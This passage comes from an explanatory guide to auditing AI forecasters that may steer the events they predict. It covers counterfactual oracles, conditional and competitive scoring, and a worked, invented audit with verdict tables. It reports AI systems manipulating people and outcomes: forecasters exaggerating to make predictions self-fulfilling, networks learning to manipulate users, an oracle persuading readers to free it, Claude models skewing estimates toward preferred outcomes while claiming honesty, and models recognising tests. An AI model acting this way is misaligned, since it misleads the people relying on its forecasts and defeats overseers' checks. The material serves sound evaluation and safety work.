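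Levin and colleagues note that some exchanges prohibit more kinds of insider-style trading than the authorities may be able to prosecute, so an evaluator should read the rules of every exchange the operator uses. The Paris bets took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which American regulators do not supervise. Mamudi (2026) reports in *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* that France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July 2026.

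Investigators in the United States may soon have better records. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. This should help investigators link accounts to an operator or its staff, but they won't be able to tell from a name on an account whether a person or an AI chose the trades. On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved another rule, on event contracts that involve certain listed activities (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The June proposal, CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), defined "gaming" and included a test for when a contract "involves" an activity.

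## Ask for forecasts that influence cannot reward

A developer can check trading records and message logs for signs that a forecaster interfered with an event, and can also remove one reason to interfere. A forecaster scored on its published forecasts can gain by exaggerating them, because an exaggerated forecast can make the outcome more certain. Researchers have proposed ways to score or question a forecaster so that it gains nothing by influencing the outcome.

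### Score only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle, in AI safety research, is a system that only answers questions. They assumed the worst case, a superintelligent oracle that could write an answer so persuasive that its readers would release it from human control. The same design works for an ordinary forecaster that might exaggerate:

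1. The forecaster gives its answer.
2. A random draw, which the forecaster can't predict, decides whether to seal the answer.
3. If the draw seals it, nobody reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast.
4. Otherwise the forecaster's run ends with a score of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

reward = I × accuracy score,

where I is 1 for a sealed forecast and 0 for a published one. Published forecasts always earn zero, so the forecaster can gain only by being right in the sealed cases, where its answer can't affect the outcome. In the merger example with R(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p, the merger has a 60% chance if the forecast stays sealed. A forecast of 60% then has an expected Brier loss of 0.24 and a forecast of 100% has one of 0.40, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

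The published number, however, is a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. Once readers see the 60%, the merger has a 66% chance. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the size of this gap in a simulation in which a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If the prediction stayed sealed, the companies made profits of 0 to 25. If investors saw it, a company made 70% of its sealed profit plus 60% of the prediction. A company with a sealed profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 when investors saw a prediction of 6. The network's error in sealed cases fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed too low by 30% of the sealed profit. For the company with a sealed profit of 6, the correct published prediction would have been 10.5.

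Customers don't get sealed forecasts, so an operator will want to seal few of them. But the forecaster learns only from the sealed ones. An operator that makes 10,000 forecasts a year and seals 1% gets 100 outcomes. Even if all 100 had a forecast of 50%, the margin of error on how often such events happen would be about 10 percentage points. Sealing 10% would cut the margin to 3 points, and sealing 0.1% would raise it to about 30. Real questions also cover many topics, so each topic gets even less feedback.

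A developer can do most of the training on past questions, whose outcomes today's forecasts can't change, and use sealed forecasts to correct errors that appear later. Sealing 1% of them may then be enough. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains one advantage that sealed forecasts still have over past questions. The forecaster can't tell which answers will count, so it can't behave well only in those cases. The same post warns that training may still produce a model that pursues something other than the intended score.

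The operator also has to make sure sealed questions get resolved. If a medical funder asks whether a treatment will work, someone must test the treatment even when nobody has read the forecast. Otherwise, the system has no outcome to score.

Leaks bring back the reward for influence. Suppose a share λ of the sealed merger forecasts leak and have their full effect. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is then

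0.6 × (1 − λ) / (1 − 1.2λ),

up to a maximum of 100%.

| Share of sealed forecasts that leak | Best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 50% | 75% |
| Two thirds or more | 100% |

Occasional leaks do little harm. If half the forecasts leak, an honest forecast of the average outcome would be 64%, so most of the rise to 75% is exaggeration.

Curious operators can cause leaks by accident. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect people to want every question answered and to rephrase a question when they don't get an answer. The second answer reaches readers and affects the outcome used to score the first.

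A rival's forecast has a similar effect. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies whose counterfactual oracles both predict semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own forecast, but accounts for people reading the other's. In the merger example, the oracles would keep responding to each other until both reached the fixed point of 75%, although neither is rewarded for influence. The companies can prevent this by using the same random draw to choose which questions to seal their forecasts on.

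*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which real readers see every forecast, so none are wasted. The forecaster plans its answer using a model of the world, and the forecast is sealed only inside that model. But nobody ever observes the imagined world, so the answers are only as good as the model's predictions of what would happen without readers.

If the operator really seals some forecasts, an evaluator can also use them to measure influence. About 200 sealed forecasts are enough to detect a 10-point shift in outcomes, provided the operator publishes far more than it seals. But the evaluator needs a different standard of honesty. A counterfactual forecaster should answer 60% about the merger whether or not people will read the forecast, and its published forecasts should look miscalibrated wherever they influence outcomes.

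### Ask what would happen after each possible reaction

Many readers want a forecast that stays right after people have reacted to it. A forecaster can provide one by giving a separate probability of the event for each way people might react. The UN's climate panel similarly projects temperatures for several emissions levels instead of guessing which level governments will choose.

Boeken and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. Suppose a forecast F can affect the outcome Y only through a reaction A, and nothing else influences both A and Y. Then

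P(Y | A, after publishing F) = P(Y | A).

The right answer no longer depends on the forecast, a property called *forecast-invariance*. This property guarantees that a correct forecast exists. Without it, someone who knows which variables affect which, but not how strongly, provably cannot be sure that one does.

In their Covid example, where any forecast above 50% triggers social distancing and so prevents the wave, no single number is correct. A conditional forecaster gives two:

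- without distancing, the probability of a wave is 100%;
- with distancing, it is 0%.

The authorities compare the numbers and choose distancing, and no wave comes. Both forecasts are correct, and both would still have been correct if the authorities had ignored them.

Short-term forecasts may not need the conditions. Boeken and colleagues mention a study that forecast Covid in Germany and Poland over a period too short for new health measures to have much effect.

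### Conditional and causal questions

The requirement that nothing else influences both the reaction and the outcome is hard to meet. Suppose 20% of banks have bad loans. Customers withdraw heavily from 80% of those banks and from 10% of the sound ones. After heavy withdrawals, 70% of the banks with bad loans fail, and 20% of the sound ones do.

A published forecast can still change the answer to a conditional question, such as how likely a bank is to fail if its customers withdraw heavily. The chance is 53%, because two thirds of the banks with heavy withdrawals have bad loans. But if the forecast frightens the customers of every bank, heavy withdrawals no longer indicate bad loans, and the chance falls to 30%.

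The 30% is also the answer to the causal question of what heavy withdrawals would do to a bank picked at random. Alexander gives a political example of the difference. A bad economy in 2026 might help the Democrats win that year's elections and then continue into 2027. A Democratic victory would then be evidence that the economy will be bad in 2027, even if Democratic policies did no harm.

Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that a forecaster could get closer to the causal answer by adding more conditions. In the bank example, it would give separate forecasts for banks with good loans and banks with bad loans. Those forecasts, 20% and 70%, stay the same however many customers the forecast frightens. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI. Alexander reports that at least one company tries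 something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

The evidence on simpler conditional questions is thin and not encouraging. About a year ago, the institute found AI systems significantly worse at them, and the systems seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts expect gradual improvement as models become more capable. In November 2026 they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on such questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute expects results from a new benchmark in a few months. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts.

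An evaluator can test whether the chosen conditions are sufficient by withholding a random selection of the conditional forecasts from publication. If banks with heavy withdrawals fail equally often whether or not the operator published their forecasts, the conditions probably capture the main way the forecasts affect failures. If the failure rates differ, the forecaster has probably left out a reaction, such as lenders cutting off the bank's credit.

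### Why conditional forecasts need their own scoring

Even a perfectly forecast-invariant question can reward a forecaster for lying, because only one of its answers can be checked against an outcome. Suppose a funder will pay for whichever of two trials the forecaster rates more likely to succeed. Trial A has a 50% chance of success and trial B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, trial A goes ahead and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the funder chooses B and the expected loss falls to 0.19. Trial A never takes place, so nobody learns that the 20% was false. Boeken and colleagues, who adapt this example from earlier work, prove that ordinary accuracy scores cannot rule out such manipulation in general.

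One of their solutions is to penalise the forecaster's error without rewarding certainty. It applies to a group of n similar events with the same forecast f and the same reaction. If a share s of the events happen, then

penalty = (s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term removes the part of the squared gap that comes from chance. On average, the penalty equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability.

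This also works for unconditional forecasts that have a fixed point. In the merger example, an honest forecast of 75% has an expected penalty of zero, and an exaggerated forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of 0.01. The ordinary Brier loss would have rewarded the same exaggeration. An evaluator can calculate the penalty from existing records if they contain enough similar events, which is plausible for loan defaults but much less so for wars. If the events are not similar, forecasts that are too high for some can cancel out forecasts that are too low for others.

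Boeken and colleagues' other solution pays the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. The funder would have to assign a number to every outcome and know roughly how much the options differ in value. The payment gives the forecaster a reason to recommend the better trial, but it does so by rewarding influence in the direction the funder wants.

### Make forecasters compete

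Hudson instead asks at least two forecasters the same conditional questions and gives each one the score

own accuracy score − average accuracy score of the others.

With two forecasters and the Brier loss, the difference between their expected losses is

(p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)²,

where q is the true probability after the chosen action. The term q(1 − q), which rewards a forecaster for making events more certain, is the same for both and cancels out.

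Hudson applies the idea to the intensive care unit, where extra care cuts some patients' risk of death from 90% to 20%. A single forecaster gets its best score by reporting a 90% risk without the care and a slightly higher risk, say 91%, with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.09 instead of the 0.16 it would get if it reported honestly and the hospital gave the care.

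If two forecasters tell the same lie, they tie, but either could do better by honestly reporting 20% for patients who get the care. Under one of Hudson's decision rules, the hospital believes the most favourable forecast for each treatment, so it provides the care. The honest forecaster then beats its rival by (0.91 − 0.20)², or about 0.50. Overstating the benefit of a bad treatment also fails, because the hospital would try it and the rival with the accurate forecast would win.

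Hudson's main theorem covers two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. It is an equilibrium for all of them to report honestly, and in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action it would have chosen if it knew those probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are correct. Forecasts for rejected actions can be wrong as long as they don't change the decision. The decision maker can get honest forecasts for other acceptable actions by sometimes choosing one at random.

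A second theorem shows that only this type of scoring rule can achieve the result without someone specifying how good each outcome is. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce honest conditional forecasts by accident.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. A simulated user tended to choose the actions whose predicted results it valued most. Hudson deliberately let the networks learn during training how their predictions affected the user's choice.

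| Training | Accuracy for the chosen action | Accuracy across all actions | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | Highest | Rose, then fell sharply | Levelled off early |
| Competition | Rose | Rose | Kept rising |

An evaluator who checked only the chosen actions would have preferred the networks that manipulated the user.

In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different versions of a network removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training in which predictions had no influence. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate version gains if the user takes an action whose result the other predicted wrongly. The results held under several changes to the set-up, including the use of Brier scores, but they come from a toy environment.

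The assumption that forecasters know the same things matters because, without it, one forecaster can win by steering the decision. In the example of the two trials, the funder might average two forecasts for each. Both forecasters know that trial A has a 50% chance. The first also knows that B has a 25% chance, but the second thinks it is 45%. If both are honest, the funder chooses A and they tie. If the first reports 10% for A, the averages become 30% for A and 35% for B. The funder then chooses B, which the second forecaster understands less well, and the first wins by (0.45 − 0.25)², or 0.04. Hudson acknowledges that the theory needs extending to forecasters with different information, although the experiments with slightly different versions did not produce dishonesty.

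The method also needs someone, such as a hospital or a funder, who chooses from a list of actions. Thousands of depositors reading a newspaper don't meet this requirement because they have no common rule for deciding what to do.

An evaluator can use the same subtraction when an operator chooses between versions of a forecaster. If each version publishes forecasts for a different set of mergers, the one that exaggerates tends to score better. But suppose both forecast the same mergers, with an honest version giving 75% and an exaggerating one 100%, and the operator publishes the average, 87.5%. The mergers then have an 82.5% chance of going through. The honest version is closer to that figure, so it scores better. The evaluator should therefore ask whether the operator compared its versions on the same questions.

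### Influence without a reward

A forecaster can influence people even when it gains nothing from doing so. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, participants played five rounds of the Newcomb game against an AI that had no score to improve and never changed how it made predictions. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adapted to its predictions. The rise came mainly from games in which the AI always predicted that people would take both rewards. Someone who saw only its record would have thought it was getting better at predicting.

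The conditional Covid forecast also has a large effect, since it leads the authorities to prevent a wave. It is meant to influence them, and they can see what they are choosing between. None of these designs stops an operator from betting on an event and then interfering with it, or a fund from backing every start-up with a forecast above 60%.

Someone may also have to choose between several correct forecasts. If forecasts of 5% and 90% for a bank's failure would each prove correct if published, honesty alone does not settle which to publish. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes separating this choice from the prediction. Under its training method, a model may predict the effects of its own forecasts, but developers may not select the model for those effects. Nor may they choose between saved versions by comparing the versions' errors after release. Separate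 software picks one of the correct forecasts according to explicit criteria that people have audited. For the bank, a sensible criterion would favour 5%, and the operator should tell readers that more than one forecast would have been correct.

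## Combine the results into a verdict

An evaluation may produce a randomised comparison, price reactions, answers to test prompts and trading records, and these may support different verdicts. The evaluator should therefore decide what evidence each verdict requires before seeing any results.

| Verdict | What the evaluator must find |
|---|---|
| Foresight | Sealed forecasts beat a reference forecaster, the operator did not affect the outcomes, and publication changed them by less than a margin fixed in advance |
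| Influence without gain in score | Publication changed the outcomes but did not lower the loss |
| Steering without evidence of aim | Publication lowered the loss by changing the outcomes, and adequate tests found no sign that the forecaster chose numbers for their effect |
| Steering with evidence of aim | Publication lowered the loss by changing the outcomes, and the forecasts depart from honest ones in a direction that serves the score or some other goal |
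| Undetermined | The tests were too weak, contradicted each other or lacked the necessary records |

Each verdict applies to one type of question, because a forecaster may foresee elections but steer mergers. Its advantage can also come partly from foresight and partly from steering. If influence doesn't improve the forecaster's score, the evaluator should separately report any evidence that the forecaster was trying to steer events.

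### An invented audit

An AI forecaster answers 4,000 questions about future events, so it can't have already seen the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen in tests on past events. The evaluator publishes a random half of the forecasts and seals the rest. A team of human forecasters answers the same questions without seeing the AI's forecasts, and nobody else sees the team's answers.

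| Forecasts | Mean Brier loss |
|---|---|
| AI, published | 0.150 |
| AI, sealed | 0.165 |
| Human team, on the sealed questions | 0.190 |

The human team is needed because a loss of 0.165 could be excellent or poor, depending on the questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) models a tournament in which the true probabilities are spread evenly from 5% to 95%. Even someone who knew every probability exactly would have an average loss of about 0.168 in that tournament.

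The AI's published loss is 0.015 lower than its sealed loss. If the loss on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.20, then

standard error = 0.20 × √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000) ≈ 0.0063,

and the 95% confidence interval is 0.015 ± 1.96 × 0.0063, or about 0.003 to 0.027. Publication therefore probably lowered the loss. Following Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's division into learning and steering, the evaluator can split the AI's whole advantage over the human team:

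0.190 − 0.150 = (0.190 − 0.165) + (0.165 − 0.150)
0.040 = 0.025 + 0.015.

Of the AI's advantage over the team, 0.025 remains when forecasts are sealed and 0.015 depends on publication. The 0.015 is uncertain enough that publication could account for anything from about a tenth to about half of the total. The 0.025 is more certain. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), the difference between two forecasters' average losses varies by chance with a standard deviation of at most the typical gap between their forecasts divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the AI and the team typically differ by 20 points across the 2,000 questions, that maximum is 0.20/√2,000, or about 0.0045, so 0.025 is far too large to be luck.

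The benchmark has to stay fixed at 0.190. If publication made events more certain, the human team would also score better on the published questions, perhaps 0.180. The AI's advantage over the team on those questions would then be 0.030, and the comparison would leave out two thirds of the steering. Tournaments that rank everyone on the same published questions have the same problem.

The interval was also calculated as if the questions were unrelated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. If the evaluator had assigned the questions in groups of ten, and losses within a group had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would run from −0.002 to 0.032 and the verdict would be undetermined. Using an AI judge to settle the questions adds another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement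 Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined two applications in which the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small because they left out sources of error such as the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions.

### Split the gap by who could act

Before assigning the questions, the evaluator marked 1,000 whose forecasts, if published, would reach someone who could affect the outcome, such as a lender or a large shareholder.

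| Reader able to affect the outcome? | Questions | Sealed loss | Published loss | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,000 | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.054 (0.029 to 0.079) |
| No | 3,000 | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0.002 (−0.012 to 0.016) |

Nearly all the steering comes from the first group. If every forecast in that group was 20% or 80%, publication moved events towards the forecast by an average of 9 points.

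The second group is what epidemiologists call a negative control, a comparison that should show no effect. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) gives an example. Breastfed children in a British study were less likely to be obese at seven, but their parents were also less likely to report pigeons getting into the house, by about the same margin. Breastfeeding could not have affected the pigeons, so differences between the families probably explained both results. Likewise, if publication had seemed to improve weather forecasts, the evaluator should have suspected a flaw in the experiment. For example, the person settling the questions may have known which forecasts were public.

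At this stage, the verdict for the first group is steering, though the aim is still untested. The verdict for the second group is provisionally foresight, if the sealed forecasts also beat the human team there and the evaluator had accepted a margin of at least 0.016.

### Add the other tests

A prediction market covered 100 of the published forecasts in the first group. In the half-hour around release, prices moved by 0.40 points per point of surprise (0.34 to 0.46), but they did not move this way in placebo windows. The verdict stays the same, but the evaluator now has evidence of one route of influence, through traders' beliefs. Prices reflect only those beliefs, so this result alone would have left the verdict undetermined, and a reaction of zero would not have overturned the experiment's result.

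The evaluator asks the system for two forecasts on each of 100 questions, one to be published and one to be sealed, then takes the difference between the two and subtracts the shift that an honest forecaster would make. The remaining exaggeration is 0.5 points (−0.9 to 1.9). Because this range includes zero, the verdict becomes "steering without evidence of aim", and the evaluator notes that the test could have missed an exaggeration of almost 2 points.

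*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends such notes, as well as trying a test on "known doses" first. One such dose could be a copy of the forecaster instructed to exaggerate by 3 points. If the test does not detect the copy's exaggeration, a clean result for the original forecaster is not enough to clear it.

Suppose instead that the system's forecasts were 6 points too high where a high forecast leads readers to make the event more likely, 4 points too low where it leads them to make the event less likely, and accurate where readers can't affect the event. Ordinary overconfidence would not produce that pattern, so the verdict would be steering with evidence of aim.

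Language models sometimes adjust their answers because of the consequences. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and a lower one would send it to a bad cause, or the reverse. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions. In one run, where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 worked its way down from 54 million to 36 million while insisting that it was being honest. The estimate affected only the donation, so this isn't a self-fulfilling forecast, but it is a reason to take seriously the possibility that an AI forecaster chooses its forecasts for their effects.

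Betley and colleagues also explain that a negative result is ambiguous because the model may not prefer either outcome. A forecaster that is indifferent to mergers might still skew its forecasts about its own developer. Claude models, for example, gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic rather than OpenAI. The prompts should therefore include some outcomes the system is likely to favour.

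The system may also recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models, and in all of them researchers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by reading the model's internal states. If the system appears to recognise the test, the finding on aim should be undetermined. Kaplan reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment for this reason. Reasoning can also hide a problem. When Kaplan trained a model on a mixture of correct and harmful medical advice, its answers with reasoning on stayed normal until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off they worsened steadily. The evaluator should therefore run the prompts with reasoning on and off.

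**Actions.** The operator's fund turns out to own shares in companies that 400 of the questions concern, 200 of them sealed. On those 200, the AI's advantage over the human team was 0.088, compared with 0.018 on the other sealed questions. Weighted by the number of questions, the total advantage now has three parts:

| Source of the advantage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sealed questions the fund could not affect | 0.016 |
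| Sealed questions the fund could affect | 0.009 |
| Publication | 0.015 |

The evaluator can credit the first part to foresight. The second could come from foresight or from the fund's votes, and the data can't separate the two because nobody restricted the votes at random. The evaluator concludes that the forecaster predicted events that neither readers nor the fund could affect, and that it steered events that readers could affect, though there is no evidence that it aimed to. The cause of its advantage on sealed questions that the fund could affect remains undetermined.

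If the operator had refused to hand over its voting records, the evaluator could not have credited any of the 0.025 to foresight. Reporting "We found no evidence of interference" would also have been misleading, because the withheld records might have contained that evidence. Similarly, under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an American standard for company audits, an auditor should ordinarily give no opinion when the client significantly restricts the audit.

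### When tests disagree

Suppose a comparison of past records suggests that publication shifts events by 9 points, while a sealing experiment on the same kind of question gives an estimate of 1 point (−2 to 4). Averaging the two estimates to get 5 would make sense only if both were unbiased. Lawlor and colleagues advise researchers to state which way each method is likely to err, and to compare methods whose errors have unrelated causes.

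Here, the forecaster's private knowledge probably makes the estimate from past records too high, and leaks make the experiment's estimate too low. Leaks alone could reduce a true shift of 9 points to a measured shift of 1 only if almost nine in ten sealed forecasts got out. Even if the measured shift were at the top of the experiment's interval, more than half would have had to get out. Unless the evaluator finds leaks on that scale, or a rival publishing the same forecasts, the verdict should rest on the experiment's estimate.

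Some tests disagree only because they measured different things. In one of Lawlor and colleagues' examples, lower blood pressure prevented less heart disease in drug trials than in studies of people whose genes keep their blood pressure low. The likely errors should have made the drugs look better, so they could not explain the difference. But the trials had lasted less than five years on average, while the genes had acted for a lifetime. A half-hour price reaction and a year of outcomes can also differ because they cover different lengths of time.

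Two statistical methods run on the same flawed record aren't independent tests, because the same error may affect both. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary methods in advance. Choosing them in advance also stops an evaluator from adding tests until one gives the desired answer.

### Many subgroups and a few important questions

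An evaluator who tests 20 independent subgroups of questions at the 0.05 level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even if the forecaster has no influence. Holm's correction limits this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every comparison, including those the user might prefer not to report. In the invented audit, the gap for questions with powerful readers passes easily with a p-value of about 0.00002, but a gap on sports questions with a p-value of 0.02 would fail.

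Medicine has stricter rules for subgroups. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* requires that the trial as a whole show a benefit, that the researchers define the subgroup by something fixed before randomisation, and that the subgroups differ from each other in a direct test. The audit meets the third requirement, since its two groups differ by 0.052 (0.023 to 0.081). Evaluators should adopt the second and third requirements but not the first, which would clear too many forecasters. Influence may exist only where readers have power, and it can be invisible in an overall average, just as a change that affected only some kinds of behaviour was invisible in Kaplan's overall score.

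Averages are even less useful for detecting a single disaster. Suppose a published forecast gives a sound bank a 90% chance of failing and starts a run that raises the true chance from 10% to 90%. The expected loss on that question falls from 0.73 to 0.09, but the average over 2,000 published questions falls by only 0.0003.

Weighting questions by what is at stake creates a different problem, because a few extreme values then dominate the average, a difficulty that *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) describes in commercial experiments. The effective number of questions is

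(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights.

If ten of the 4,000 questions count 1,000 times as much as the others, the audit is only as precise as one with about 20 equally weighted questions. An auditor would do better to list the most important questions in advance and investigate each separately, by finding out who read the forecast, what they did next and what else they knew. One case will rarely settle whether a forecaster steers events, but it might if the investigation turns up an email or a trading order.

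### The likeliest mistakes

The most common false alarm in these audits is probably blaming the forecast for a change that would have happened anyway, because the forecaster and the market saw the same news, though nobody has counted the errors. Auditors can check for this by comparing published forecasts with sealed ones. If market prices move 5 points towards published forecasts over the following month, and 4 points towards sealed ones, publication explains only about 1 point.

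The most common way to wrongly clear a forecaster of steering events is probably to test mostly questions that no reader can affect. If only 100 of the 4,000 questions had powerful readers, the same difference of 0.054 on those questions would add about 0.001 to the overall gap. The evaluator couldn't detect that, because the interval around the gap extends 0.012 in each direction.

### What the evaluator should disclose

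Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they disclosed various matters. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds that evaluators should disclose unreported runs and who received the results at each stage. For a forecaster, the published report should include:

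- the questions, who could affect each outcome, and any questions left out, with reasons;
- the hashes of the sealed forecasts and, once the outcomes are known, the forecasts themselves;
- the losses and event frequencies in both groups, with intervals and the smallest effect the audit could reliably detect;
- every test and subgroup, including those that found nothing;
- any leaks, and any records the operator withheld;
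- who paid for the audit, and who saw the results early.

The audit report should also state when the verdict expires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that audit findings should list the conditions under which they hold and should lapse when those conditions change. For a forecaster, such changes include a new version of the model, an operator that starts to trade, and a much larger audience. The estimate of 0.015 in the invented audit would no longer apply if a national newspaper started printing the forecasts, because they would reach many more people who could affect the outcomes.
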